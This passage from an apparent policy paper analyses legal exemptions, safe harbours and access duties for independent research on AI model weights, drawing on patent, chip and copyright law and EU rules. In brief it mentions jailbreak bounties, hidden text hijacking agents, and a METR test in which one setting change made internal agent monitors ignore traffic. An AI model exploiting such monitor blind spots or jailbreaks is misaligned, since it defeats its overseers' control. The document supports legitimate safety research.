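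US courts have limited section 271(e)(1) in ways that a drafter should avoid repeating. In Proveris v. Innovasystems (2008), the Federal Circuit refused to protect a company that sold a device for measuring nasal sprays because the device itself did not need FDA approval, even though customers used it to gather data for the FDA. A firm that builds testing software from a protected model and sells it to safety auditors could be denied an exemption for a similar reason.

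In Momenta v. Teva (2015), the same court held that the exemption did not cover routine quality tests on each batch of a drug that a company was already selling, even though the FDA required them. That limit makes some sense for drugs, because the tests were part of making a product for sale. The same limit would leave a serious gap for AI, since evaluators often can't test a model until it is on the market, and companies keep changing models after release. An AI exemption should say that it applies both before and after release.

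### The revised European rule

The EU has just rewritten its regulatory-testing exemption as part of new pharmaceutical legislation, which the European Parliament approved on 25 November 2026 and the EU published on 3 December. The legislation enters into force on 23 December, and most of it applies from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The exemption is in Directive 2026/2649, which member states must carry into national law, so researchers can't rely on the new wording yet.

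The old rule, Article 10(6) of Directive 2001/83, protected "necessary studies and trials" for approval of generic and similar medicines. Some member states read it as covering only generics, while Germany also covered trials of new medicines. In 2013 Poland's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer infringed a patent by supplying the active ingredient to another company for that company's trials. According to the Spanish law firm GA-P (2026), the European Commission wanted the new rule to harmonise who benefits and what they may do.

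The drafters did this with lists. The agreed text, numbered Article 85 in the draft, covers studies, trials and other activities needed for the following purposes, which Mondaq sets out:

- obtaining approval to market a medicine, and later changes to that approval;
- health technology assessment, in which authorities judge how well a treatment works compared with others;
- obtaining approval for pricing and reimbursement;
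- meeting practical requirements that follow from these activities;
- bidding for public contracts, as long as the company doesn't sell, offer or market the medicine while the patent lasts.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Council and Parliament agree on the EU Pharma Package*, the permitted acts include making, selling, supplying, storing, importing, using and buying the medicine, and third-party suppliers and service providers have the same protection. The Polish manufacturer would probably have won under this wording. An equivalent exemption for AI would protect a cloud company that hosts weights for an auditor, or a contractor that runs the auditor's tests. An exemption that named only "researchers" might leave both open to a claim.

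The longer list of purposes was more controversial. IBA's *The Bolar exemption in European pharmaceutical law* recounts that national governments were sceptical of business-related activities, but Parliament's position largely prevailed, on condition that nobody uses the medicine commercially during the patent term. Wolters Kluwer's *The proposed broader "Bolar" Exception* had already raised the objection that an earlier version went further than world trade rules allow. Bidding for a hospital contract is indeed very different from running an experiment. The comparable list for AI would be shorter, perhaps covering tests for a regulator, a public buyer, an insurer or a court. A public buyer has good reason to test a chatbot before putting it in schools, and the test does the owner no harm if the school then has to buy the chatbot in the normal way.

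The reform has also left a cross-reference out of date. Article 27(d) of the Unified Patent Court Agreement exempts acts that Article 10(6) of the old directive allows, and a footnote extends the reference to "any subsequent amendments". But the new directive repeals the old one, as InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) records, and a replacement may not count as an amendment. Judges will probably read the reference as pointing to the new rule, since nobody intended to abolish the exemption. AI laws change faster than medicines laws, so an exemption for model weights should describe the permitted tests itself rather than cite an article in another statute.

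### Copying a chip to analyse it

Congress created a separate right for chip layouts in 1984, when copyright and patents seemed poorly suited to them. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act gives the owner of a "mask work" (the pattern of layers that makes up a chip) 10 years of control over copying it and selling chips that contain it. Chips then, much like model weights now, were expensive to design and cheap to copy, since a competitor could photograph a chip's layers and reproduce them.

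Chip engineers also routinely studied each other's products, and Congress wanted them to continue. Section 906 therefore lets anyone copy a mask work solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the concepts, techniques, circuitry or organisation in it. Whoever does the analysis may then use the results in an original mask work and sell the chips. This second permission is unusually generous because it lets a direct competitor profit from what it has learned.

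In Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices (1992), the Federal Circuit had to decide how much of a chip's design a competitor may copy. In Brooktree's chips for colour displays, one memory cell, repeated thousands of times, filled about 80% of the area. AMD's competing chip had a very similar cell. AMD said it had reverse engineered Brooktree's chip lawfully and offered a long paper trail of its design work as evidence.

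Brooktree told the jury that AMD's engineers had at first miscounted the transistors in the cell as eight, and that much of the paper trail recorded their attempts to make other designs work. By Brooktree's account, the engineers then looked at its chip again, found ten transistors, and soon settled on a matching layout. The jury found for Brooktree, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict. A large file of design records does not prove that the final product is original, and copying the most important part of a chip can infringe even if the rest is different.

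Section 906 is a better model for interpretability research than any of the patent rules, because it expressly allows the copying that analysis usually requires. A similar clause would let the student who got Llama from a colleague load the weights into memory and inspect them. Section 906 also covers teaching, which Liao's proposed exception does not mention. The drafter would have to add permission to run and modify the weights, because a researcher learns little from a weights file without running it, whereas an engineer can learn a lot from a photograph of a chip.

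The second part of section 906 would also be valuable. Suppose an interpretability team discovers that Llama uses a particular internal mechanism to handle long documents, and another company designs its next model to use the same mechanism. Under Liao's exception, the company might be unsure whether it could use the discovery. Safety research is most useful if developers can build on its findings, and a clause modelled on section 906 would let them do so.

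But originality is much harder to define for model weights than for chip layouts, which a court can compare side by side. If a company distills a rival's model into a new one, the new model may share none of the rival's weights and have a different architecture, so comparing the weights would suggest that it was original. A model lightly fine-tuned for an unrelated purpose would keep nearly all the same weights and look like a copy. The structural similarities that helped Douyin win its case would be much less useful against a distiller.

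The test for model weights should therefore be how the developer obtained them. Training a model from scratch with a technique discovered in Llama would be lawful, but starting from Llama's weights or training on Llama's answers would not count as using the results of analysis. Developers can keep training logs that show which they did, but the logs would need checking because AMD also had plenty of records.

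### Published inventions and secret weights

In exchange for the exclusive right, a patent applicant must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office publishes the description. A physicist who wanted to test Madey's ideas could read his patents and, with enough money, build the equipment. She would then need only permission, which an experimental-use exemption supplies. Chip designs are not published in this way, but anyone can buy a chip and open it.

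The owner of a closed model publishes nothing comparable to a patent specification. Even a detailed technical report on ChatGPT would not let a reader reconstruct its weights, because they depend on the training data, a great deal of computing power and some chance. Customers also do not receive a copy of the model that they could open and examine as they could a chip. An exemption modelled on Article 27(b) or section 906 would therefore help an interpretability researcher study Llama but not ChatGPT.

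A milder version of this problem arises in patent law with living things. An inventor often can't describe a new bacterium well enough for someone else to produce it. Patent offices therefore require the inventor to deposit a sample with a recognised collection if the public has no other way to get the bacterium. Under the European Patent Office's rules, other people can request samples after publication, but they must promise to use them only for experiments and not to pass them on while the patent is in force. Until the office grants the patent, the inventor can insist that only an independent expert receives a sample.

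Legislators could attach a similar condition to a right in model weights. A company that wanted the right would deposit its weights with a secure institution, where approved researchers could study them. The public would then get something in return for the exclusive right, which it otherwise would not for closed models under Liao's proposal. Depositing weights would be much riskier than depositing a bacterium, because a leaked file could spread around the world in hours and some models can help people do serious harm. Researchers would therefore probably have to work on the institution's computers and leave without a copy.

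Companies could also refuse the bargain. Inventors can already keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, and OpenAI might reasonably prefer trade-secret protection to handing over its weights. A deposit condition would then provide access only to models whose owners valued the new right more than secrecy, and these might not be the models that most need testing.

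## Protection from lawsuits or a duty to give access

Protection from lawsuits helps only researchers who already have access to a model. Someone who wants to read ChatGPT's activations or inspect the logs of an incident needs a law or an agreement that obliges the company to give access. Researchers who query closed models through an API have partial access, and need both protection from lawsuits and some assurance that they will keep their accounts.

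### Safe harbours for lawsuits and for accounts

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies voluntarily offer two safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

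The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, hear appeals, and restore any account it had wrongly suspended. It could not block a study merely because the results might hurt the company. This promise is weaker than the promise not to sue, because a company's filters can't easily distinguish red-teaming from criminal use. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggested that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse.

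In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed other people's data, they would stop the test and delete the data. A court could decide afterwards whether a researcher had followed the rules, so the company would not be the only judge of her good faith.

A company can waive only its own claims. OpenAI, for example, could not waive the rights of songwriters whose lyrics its model has memorised. A company's waiver also would not protect researchers from prosecution in countries where it is a crime to generate certain images, even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues left that problem to governments.

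A waiver could still help under the two US distillation bills, because both exclude model training that the owner has expressly authorised. A foreign red team that trained an attacking model with the company's express permission would fall outside both bills. But the proposed safe harbour covers investigating how a model behaves, so it probably wouldn't cover the Montreal laboratory, which wants a model's answers to build a classifier.

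*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also backed a safe harbour for outside evaluators, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argued that the safe harbour should cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Under its proposal, researchers would have to show that they had met the conditions, including following disclosed rules of engagement and not misusing sensitive information. Companies could adopt such terms now, without legislation. If a legislature imposed them, the protection against suspension would amount to a mild duty to give access, because a company would have to keep serving a researcher whose account it wanted to suspend.

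### What companies promise now

In July 2023, many leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, they had kept that promise unevenly, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

HackerOne runs programmes in which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for a reward. In January 2026, it published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts them agrees not to sue researchers, to grant them a limited exemption from its terms of service, and to support them if a third party sues them over authorised work. HackerOne's guidance says that a company should not decide by itself whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively.

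These terms bind only companies that adopt them, and only for systems they own or control. A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model could authorise tests of its chatbot, but not of the model underneath. Adopting the terms does not widen the range of systems a company has opened to testing. HackerOne's announcement contains no explicit promise that researchers' accounts won't be banned, although a company that has waived its terms of service would have trouble justifying a ban for breaking them. The announcement names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but this does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI terms. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes.

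In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for reports of safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, which are the tests most likely to get a researcher suspended.

OpenAI handles some jailbreaks in private. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five dangerous biology questions. Testers had to apply or receive an invitation, and a non-disclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward. Secrecy is easy to defend for a prompt that gets a model to help with biological weapons. But a researcher who wants to tell the public that the safeguards failed would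 do better to work outside the programme, even though she has no protection there.

Under its disclosure policy for security vulnerabilities, Anthropic supports publication and asks researchers to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic has separately invited researchers to submit jailbreaks that unlock hacking help from Claude Fable 5, one of its 2026 models.

All these programmes let the company choose what outsiders may test. That is reasonable when the company is paying for the results, but it excludes tests the company does not want anyone to run.

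### Duties to let outsiders in

Legislators and governments have tried several ways of getting outsiders into companies. They differ most in who chooses the outsider.

| Arrangement | Who gets in | To what | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data held by very large platforms and search engines | Article 40 has no rule on fees |
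| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | A general-purpose model, including its source code | The Commission, for its own evaluations |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outside evaluators whom the company accepts | The model, including a version with few safeguards | The company gives free access |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the company retains | Evidence of whether the company obeyed the law | The company |
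| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Model safety and internal controls | The company |

#### Platform data in the EU

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is the only one of these that gives ordinary academics their own way to get access. It doesn't cover AI models as such, but drafters can learn from how it has worked. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts. For non-public data, they apply to a regulator, which vets them and then requests the data from the platform.

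To pass the vetting, an applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must show that she can keep the data secure and that she needs it to study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. She must also commit to publishing her results free of charge. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

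The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026), and started slowly. Most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most applications depend on the Irish regulator. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a law firm's note, said that the regulator had not yet used its power to request data and had reportedly rejected one application. In May, almost seven months after the route opened, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) still described preparations for the first requests.

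The public-data route has produced more results. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, and *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) discusses the part of the decision that concerns researchers. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data through its API until the end of June, without quotas. The group wanted to study risks to the Hungarian elections (Tech Policy Press, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, 2026). A drafter could conclude that researchers should be able to go to court themselves, because the elections might have been over if the group had needed a regulator to act first.

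#### AI models in the EU

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is complying, if the documents it has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

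This is probably the strongest tool for white-box testing of a closed model, but an interpretability researcher can't invoke it. If the Commission appointed her as an expert, she would be answering its question rather than her own.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when an early search finds nobody suitable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes this commitment from an appendix to the Code.

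After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The Code therefore combines an access duty with both of the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

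Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies give outside evaluators access to study systemic risks, so a study of political bias might not qualify. Each company also sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, though it must publish them. Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025.

#### Audits in the United States

Illinois passed the first US state law to require outside audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, companies that build frontier models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also sets rules on access and on publishing the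 audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, including the requirement to publish a safety framework. An audit could reveal that the company skipped tests it had promised to run. It is unlikely to produce new knowledge about how models work, and it gives other researchers no access.

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the deadline for standards on internal controls is in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies are therefore choosing their auditors before the standards for the audits have been settled.

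The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, the newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026. Under such a law, companies could not choose their own examiners, but academics would still not have this access.

### Supervised access on the owner's premises

The main objection to access duties is that weights or trade secrets will leak. One response is what Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work in a company's offices with roughly the same access as an employee who does similar work.

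METR ran the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the software mislabel an agent's traffic, so the monitors mostly ignored it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have spotted this. The second was the investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

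Later in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Either company could withdraw its promise.

#### Security

The evaluator METR disclosed that thieves stole one of its API keys in 2026 and that attackers later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

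Working on the premises avoids sending such keys over the internet. Experts in American patent cases already work this way, reading the other side's source code on secured computers at its lawyers' offices, with every inspection logged and no copies removed. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. Similar rules would let an interpretability researcher run experiments on closed weights without having a copy.

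She would still remember what she learned, and might overhear things unrelated to her study. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor, as some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. They add that a company's own engineers can often leave for a rival immediately. These measures suit professional evaluators, but the wait is harder to ask of a doctoral student, who may need a job at a competitor a few months after her study ends.

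#### Trade secrets and the courts

Forcing a company to show its secrets to an evaluator may also expose them to other people. Once an outsider holds a document, a court may order her to produce it. Capital One, for example, had to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn the company of any such demand and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but the court may refuse.

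Charnock and colleagues worry that under a voluntary system, only companies that invite evaluators in take on this risk. That is a reason to require every company to give access, or at least not to rely on their goodwill.

A duty to give access could also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets that a pesticide company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after the law made clear that disclosure was possible. A duty to give supervised access would therefore be less vulnerable to challenge if legislators made it a condition of a new exclusive right, since a company that claimed the right would know the terms in advance.

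#### Cost

Evaluators on the premises need vetting, laptops, supervision and staff who will answer their questions. The investigation at OpenAI was meant to take two days and took six. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to far exceed the costs, but they don't estimate either. They cite OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a few weeks of an engineer's time seems small by comparison.

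The cost of giving access is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that earn over $500 million a year. The shortage of qualified evaluators and the cost to researchers are more serious problems. METR runs on donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but a university group that had to move to San Francisco for three weeks to study a model would need a grant. A duty to give access without funding for researchers would therefore mostly help organisations like METR.

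#### Independence

An evaluator who needs a company to invite her back has a reason to judge it leniently. Partly for this reason, METR takes donations rather than fees, but companies still give it access to their models and free use of them. Charnock and colleagues recommend rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest, and letting evaluators control their own reports. The company could remove only sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the missing parts mattered.

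These rules would help, but they don't deal with who gets invited to test a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, while promising wide-ranging access to the group that had investigated OpenAI. Anthropic may have had good reasons. But if a company can pick its examiners, the public can't tell whether it picked lenient ones. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the findings come out, which would defeat much of the purpose of testing. A regulator that assigned evaluators, or at least approved them, would solve more of the problem than any rule about their conduct.

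### Which research each instrument can serve

Behavioural evaluations and jailbreak tests of a closed model need both safe harbours, and an exemption from an exclusive right would add little. Tests of whether an API leaks parameters also need both safe harbours, and under a law like Liao's they would need an exemption or the owner's waiver as well.

Researchers need only an exemption to do interpretability work or fine-tuning tests on an open-weight model. To do the same work on a closed model, they need supervised access or an appointment under Article 92. Results from closed models may be harder to publish, because the company will want to screen them first. Incident investigations also need access, preferably on terms agreed before an incident occurs.

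None of the access duties would help the Montreal laboratory, which can already get the model's answers and lacks only permission to train on them.

Reproducing past studies gets the least help, because audits and evaluations mostly examine the models a company is using or selling now. An access duty would help only if it also required companies to preserve retired models and let researchers run them, perhaps in the same supervised rooms.

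## Who may use the exemption

A law can limit a research exemption to certain people, such as university staff, or open it to anyone who behaves in a certain way. US copyright regulations do both. Under the Librarian of Congress's 2024 rule on section 1201 (in Law360's copy), an exemption can be limited "by reference to the use or user". The choice matters for AI because some people who find flaws in models, such as Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney banned, don't work at universities.

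### Status, conduct and mixed tests

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exemption based on the user's status, which lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining. The directive defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body "the primary goal of which is to conduct scientific research" or to provide teaching that includes research. The organisation must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises.

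The US Justice Department adopted a test based on conduct in 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The researcher must use the findings "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the class of machines or online services being tested, or of their users. Someone who claims to be doing research but looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner fails the test.

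In the text published by GovInfo, the standing section 1201 exemption for security research has almost the same definition as the Justice Department's, but it requires "an environment designed to avoid any harm" where the Department wrote "manner". A voting machine on a laboratory bench meets that requirement, but ChatGPT may not, because a tester shares it with millions of customers. The Department's wording suits hosted models better. Unlike the exemption, it also doesn't require the tester to have lawfully acquired the machine or obtained its operator's authorisation.

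Congress's exemption for encryption research depends on both the researcher's background and her conduct. Section 1201(g), in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, requires courts to consider whether she studies or works in the field or is "appropriately trained or experienced". Courts must also consider whether she shared her results in a way that advances knowledge or in a way that helps infringers, and whether and when she gave them to the copyright owner. She must make a good-faith effort to get permission before starting, but she doesn't have to get it.

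Section 1201(j), on security testing, is stricter. It protects only testing "with the authorization of the owner or operator" of the computer.

### Five people test Llama

Suppose Meta had an exclusive right in Llama's weights, and five honest, careful people copied the model without permission to find out whether a little extra training would remove its safeguards. The table shows which of them would qualify under each test if a legislature adapted it to model weights and treated removable safeguards as a security flaw.

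| | EU research organisation | 2022 conduct test | Section 1201(g) factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| University team | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it tried to get permission |
| Company that sells evaluations | Only if research is its main goal and it reinvests all its profits in research, or it has a recognised public mission | Yes | Yes, if it tried to get permission |
| Self-taught tester with no employer | No | Yes | Doubtful, unless she can show enough experience |
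| Journalist | No | Probably, if the story mainly warns people about the flaw | Doubtful, for lack of training |
| Safety team at a rival developer | No | Yes, if testing is its only purpose | Yes, if it tried to get permission |

Section 1201(j) treats all five alike, requiring permission from the owner or operator of the computer being tested. Someone who runs Llama on her own computer can arguably authorise herself, but she would need OpenAI's permission to test ChatGPT. If a drafter changed the rule to require permission from the model's owner, the exemption would protect only people who already had that permission and so didn't need an exemption.

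The status test wrongly excludes the most people. *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), by the computer scientists Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, describes the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacker conference where participants test voting machines. Participants have found exploitable flaws in several systems that American states were using at the time. Blaze and Bellovin were asking to keep the existing exemption, so they had a reason to stress its benefits, but the Voting Village is still a good example of useful research that a university-only rule would hinder.

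University affiliation doesn't ensure that research is careful, either. The EU definition would admit a team that left a dangerous modified model on an open server, unless the exemption had separate security rules. It would also make researchers depend on their institutions to accept legal risks that a tester working alone can decide to take herself. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic's *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (2020) warns that institutions' lawyers often avoid risk even when a project is probably legal, and that many don't know security research well.

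The main advantage of a status test is that it is easy to apply. A university can tell whether it qualifies before it starts a project, whereas a self-taught tester may have to wait for a court to decide whether she acted in good faith. The drawback is that excluded groups have to ask for a new rule. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, in 2024 the Register recommended refusing a proposal to extend a section 1201 exemption for online teaching to for-profit and unaccredited course providers.

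### Problems with the conduct test

A conduct test covers the right people only if it describes their work. Someone checking a chatbot for racial bias isn't obviously looking for a security flaw, so all five testers could lose their protection if they studied bias instead. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says existing protections for security research may not cover testing for discrimination, inaccuracy or fake intimate images. The Copyright Office left that gap open when it refused the AI petition. An exemption for AI should therefore list the kinds of flaw it covers, or refer to harmful or unreliable behaviour as well as security.

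The word "solely" is another problem, because a doctoral student who looks for flaws in Llama also wants to publish a paper and get her degree. In the 2018 section 1201 rulemaking, the computer scientists Felten and Halderman asked the Copyright Office to remove "solely" from the security-research exemption, but the exemption still contains it. Courts might well ignore the student's career motives, but would be less likely to overlook a rival developer's wish to learn how Llama works.

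The rival's safety team is the hardest of the five to classify. It has the skill and computing power to find flaws, and if it fixes the same flaw in its own chatbot, it arguably promotes the safety of the whole class of services, as the 2022 test requires. But its colleagues could use the same copy of the weights to improve a competing product. Excluding the team would prevent some good research, while admitting it without conditions would give a competitor an excuse to copy the model. A better rule would admit the team but restrict what the company may do with the weights and the results.

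Journalists need protection when they report on someone else's tests as well as when they run their own. Blaze and Bellovin know of software makers that have threatened to sue journalists for reporting on other people's security research. An exemption that covered only testers would not protect this reporting, so the exemption should also cover people who publish a tester's findings.

The 2022 policy only partly protects researchers. It requires prosecutors to consult the Justice Department's computer-crime section before bringing charges, and to inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to proceed against its advice. Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a charge. But as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, the policy has no effect on civil claims, so X could still have sued the Center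 for Countering Digital Hate. A legislature could put the Department's definition into a statute and apply it to civil claims too.

### Training and employment as factors

The factors in section 1201(g) were meant to help courts tell a legitimate researcher from a hacker who uses research as a cover. The *Joint Study of Section 1201(g) of The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, which the U.S. Copyright Office and NTIA wrote in 2000, summarises 13 public comments on these factors. Some commenters worried that the training factor would exclude cryptographers, who are often self-taught and learn from each other online. Others wanted to narrow the factor and limit the exemption to academic, government and commercial researchers.

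None of the 13 comments identified an actual effect on research, because the ban on circumvention was not yet in force. The worry about self-taught people is still reasonable, and probably applies even more to jailbreaking, which requires no formal training. Training is useful evidence that someone could handle dangerous material safely, but weak evidence that she is honest.

One commenter objected that the factor on sharing results assumes research either advances knowledge or helps infringers, when it can do both. For example, a paper on how to remove Llama's safeguards would help Meta fix them and help others remove them. Courts could instead ask whether the researcher took reasonable care in deciding what to publish and when.

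In 2017 the Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Study* advised Congress to expand the exemptions for security and encryption research. Techdirt's *Copyright Office Realizes The DMCA Fucks With Security Research* quotes the recommendations, which include easing the permission requirement in section 1201(j) and dropping or clarifying that section's list of factors. Harley Geiger, then at the security company Rapid7, told CyberScoop that the permission requirement was "incredibly burdensome on good faith researchers". Congress has left both the permission requirement and the factors in the statute, which is a good reason to word any exemption in a model-weight law carefully from the start.

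### Foreign researchers

Exemptions that depend on a researcher's status often exclude foreign researchers without mentioning them. The section 1201 exemptions for text and data mining cover researchers at non-profit universities accredited by a "nationally recognized" agency. A university laboratory in Montreal would probably fail that test, even if it did the same work as one in Boston.

Under the two US distillation bills, only foreign persons can be attackers, so an exemption limited to American universities would protect almost nobody who needed it. Congress could cover foreign researchers except those in countries of concern. That would exclude a Beijing academic who publishes everything she finds, but admit a Singapore laboratory that quietly passes its data to a Chinese AI company. A test based on who receives the data would be more accurate, though officials can check an address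 much more easily.

An exclusive right in weights raises a smaller problem for foreign researchers, because national intellectual property rights generally cover only acts within the country. The main risk is to foreign students and visiting researchers working there. They would qualify for the exemption if it depended on their institution rather than their citizenship.

### Commercial funding

Companies fund a lot of research, so an exemption that excluded every organisation with commercial funding would exclude many universities. The EU definition instead bars companies with decisive influence over a research organisation from getting preferential access to its results. Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* discusses a Court of Justice ruling on a similar definition in the EU's state-aid rules. The court treated the organisation's primary goal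 as the key criterion. Those rules let a research organisation do business if it accounts for that business separately.

A ban on preferential access that covers only companies that control the university would miss those that just pay for its research. A rival developer could fund a laboratory's study of Llama and get the results months before anyone else. Drafters could extend the ban to any funder that develops competing models, and require researchers to disclose their funding. Extending it to every funder would go too far, because an evaluation company's customers reasonably expect to see the results they paid for.

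Drafters who borrow the term "research organisation" should also copy its definition. NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, uses the same term for bodies that do applied research for commercial purposes, and excludes educational institutions (European Union Agency for Railways, *Research organisation*, glossary entry). An exemption that referred to the NIS 2 definition by mistake would cover commercial laboratories but not universities.

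### Notice and registration

Owners would like advance notice of a test, but for hosted models, notice could ruin the test by showing the owner which account to treat differently. It also gives the owner time to send a threatening letter, like the one that made Felten's team withdraw its paper.

Section 1201(g) requires only that researchers try to get permission, but even this drew complaints in 2000. Several commenters found it unclear whom a researcher had to ask and how hard she had to try. One saw no benefit to the copyright owner "except to discourage research", since the researcher could go ahead anyway. Another commenter wanted researchers to obtain written notice from the owner of the encryption system and to promise not to disclose technical results in return for permission. That would have let the owner of a weak system keep its weaknesses secret.

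Requiring researchers to notify the owner after a test is much easier to justify, because the owner can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. An exemption could require researchers to report serious flaws to the owner before publishing the details, and let them publish after a fixed deadline even if the owner hasn't replied. It should not require them to report every harmless result.

Registration with an independent body could help researchers if it were voluntary and confidential. A foreign red team could file its plan before sending thousands of queries, then use the dated plan to show officials that it did not intend to train a competing model. If registration were compulsory, most of the people caught without it would be honest people who hadn't heard of the requirement.

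### Different rules for interfaces and weights

The case for tiers is that some research acts are much riskier than others. Anyone with an account can already send prompts to ChatGPT, and OpenAI can cut them off if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a leaked weights file. An exemption could therefore let anyone who meets a conduct test do research through a public interface, and let only vetted groups handle weights.

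Section 1201's regulations already contain similar exemptions, though for different works. The security-research exemption is open to anyone. The text-mining exemptions are limited to universities, which must keep the unlocked films or books secure and restrict access to authorised researchers with authenticated logins. A copyright owner that reasonably believes its work is in the collection can ask the university how it is protected.

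Whether researchers need vetting should depend on whether the weights are already public, not on whether they handle weights at all. A student with a copy of Llama can't leak anything that isn't already public, so vetting her would achieve nothing. Vetting makes sense for the unpublished weights of a powerful model. But an exemption doesn't give anyone those weights, so the vetting requirement would mostly matter if owners also had a duty to give researchers access, or when someone extracts weights that the owner tried to keep secret.

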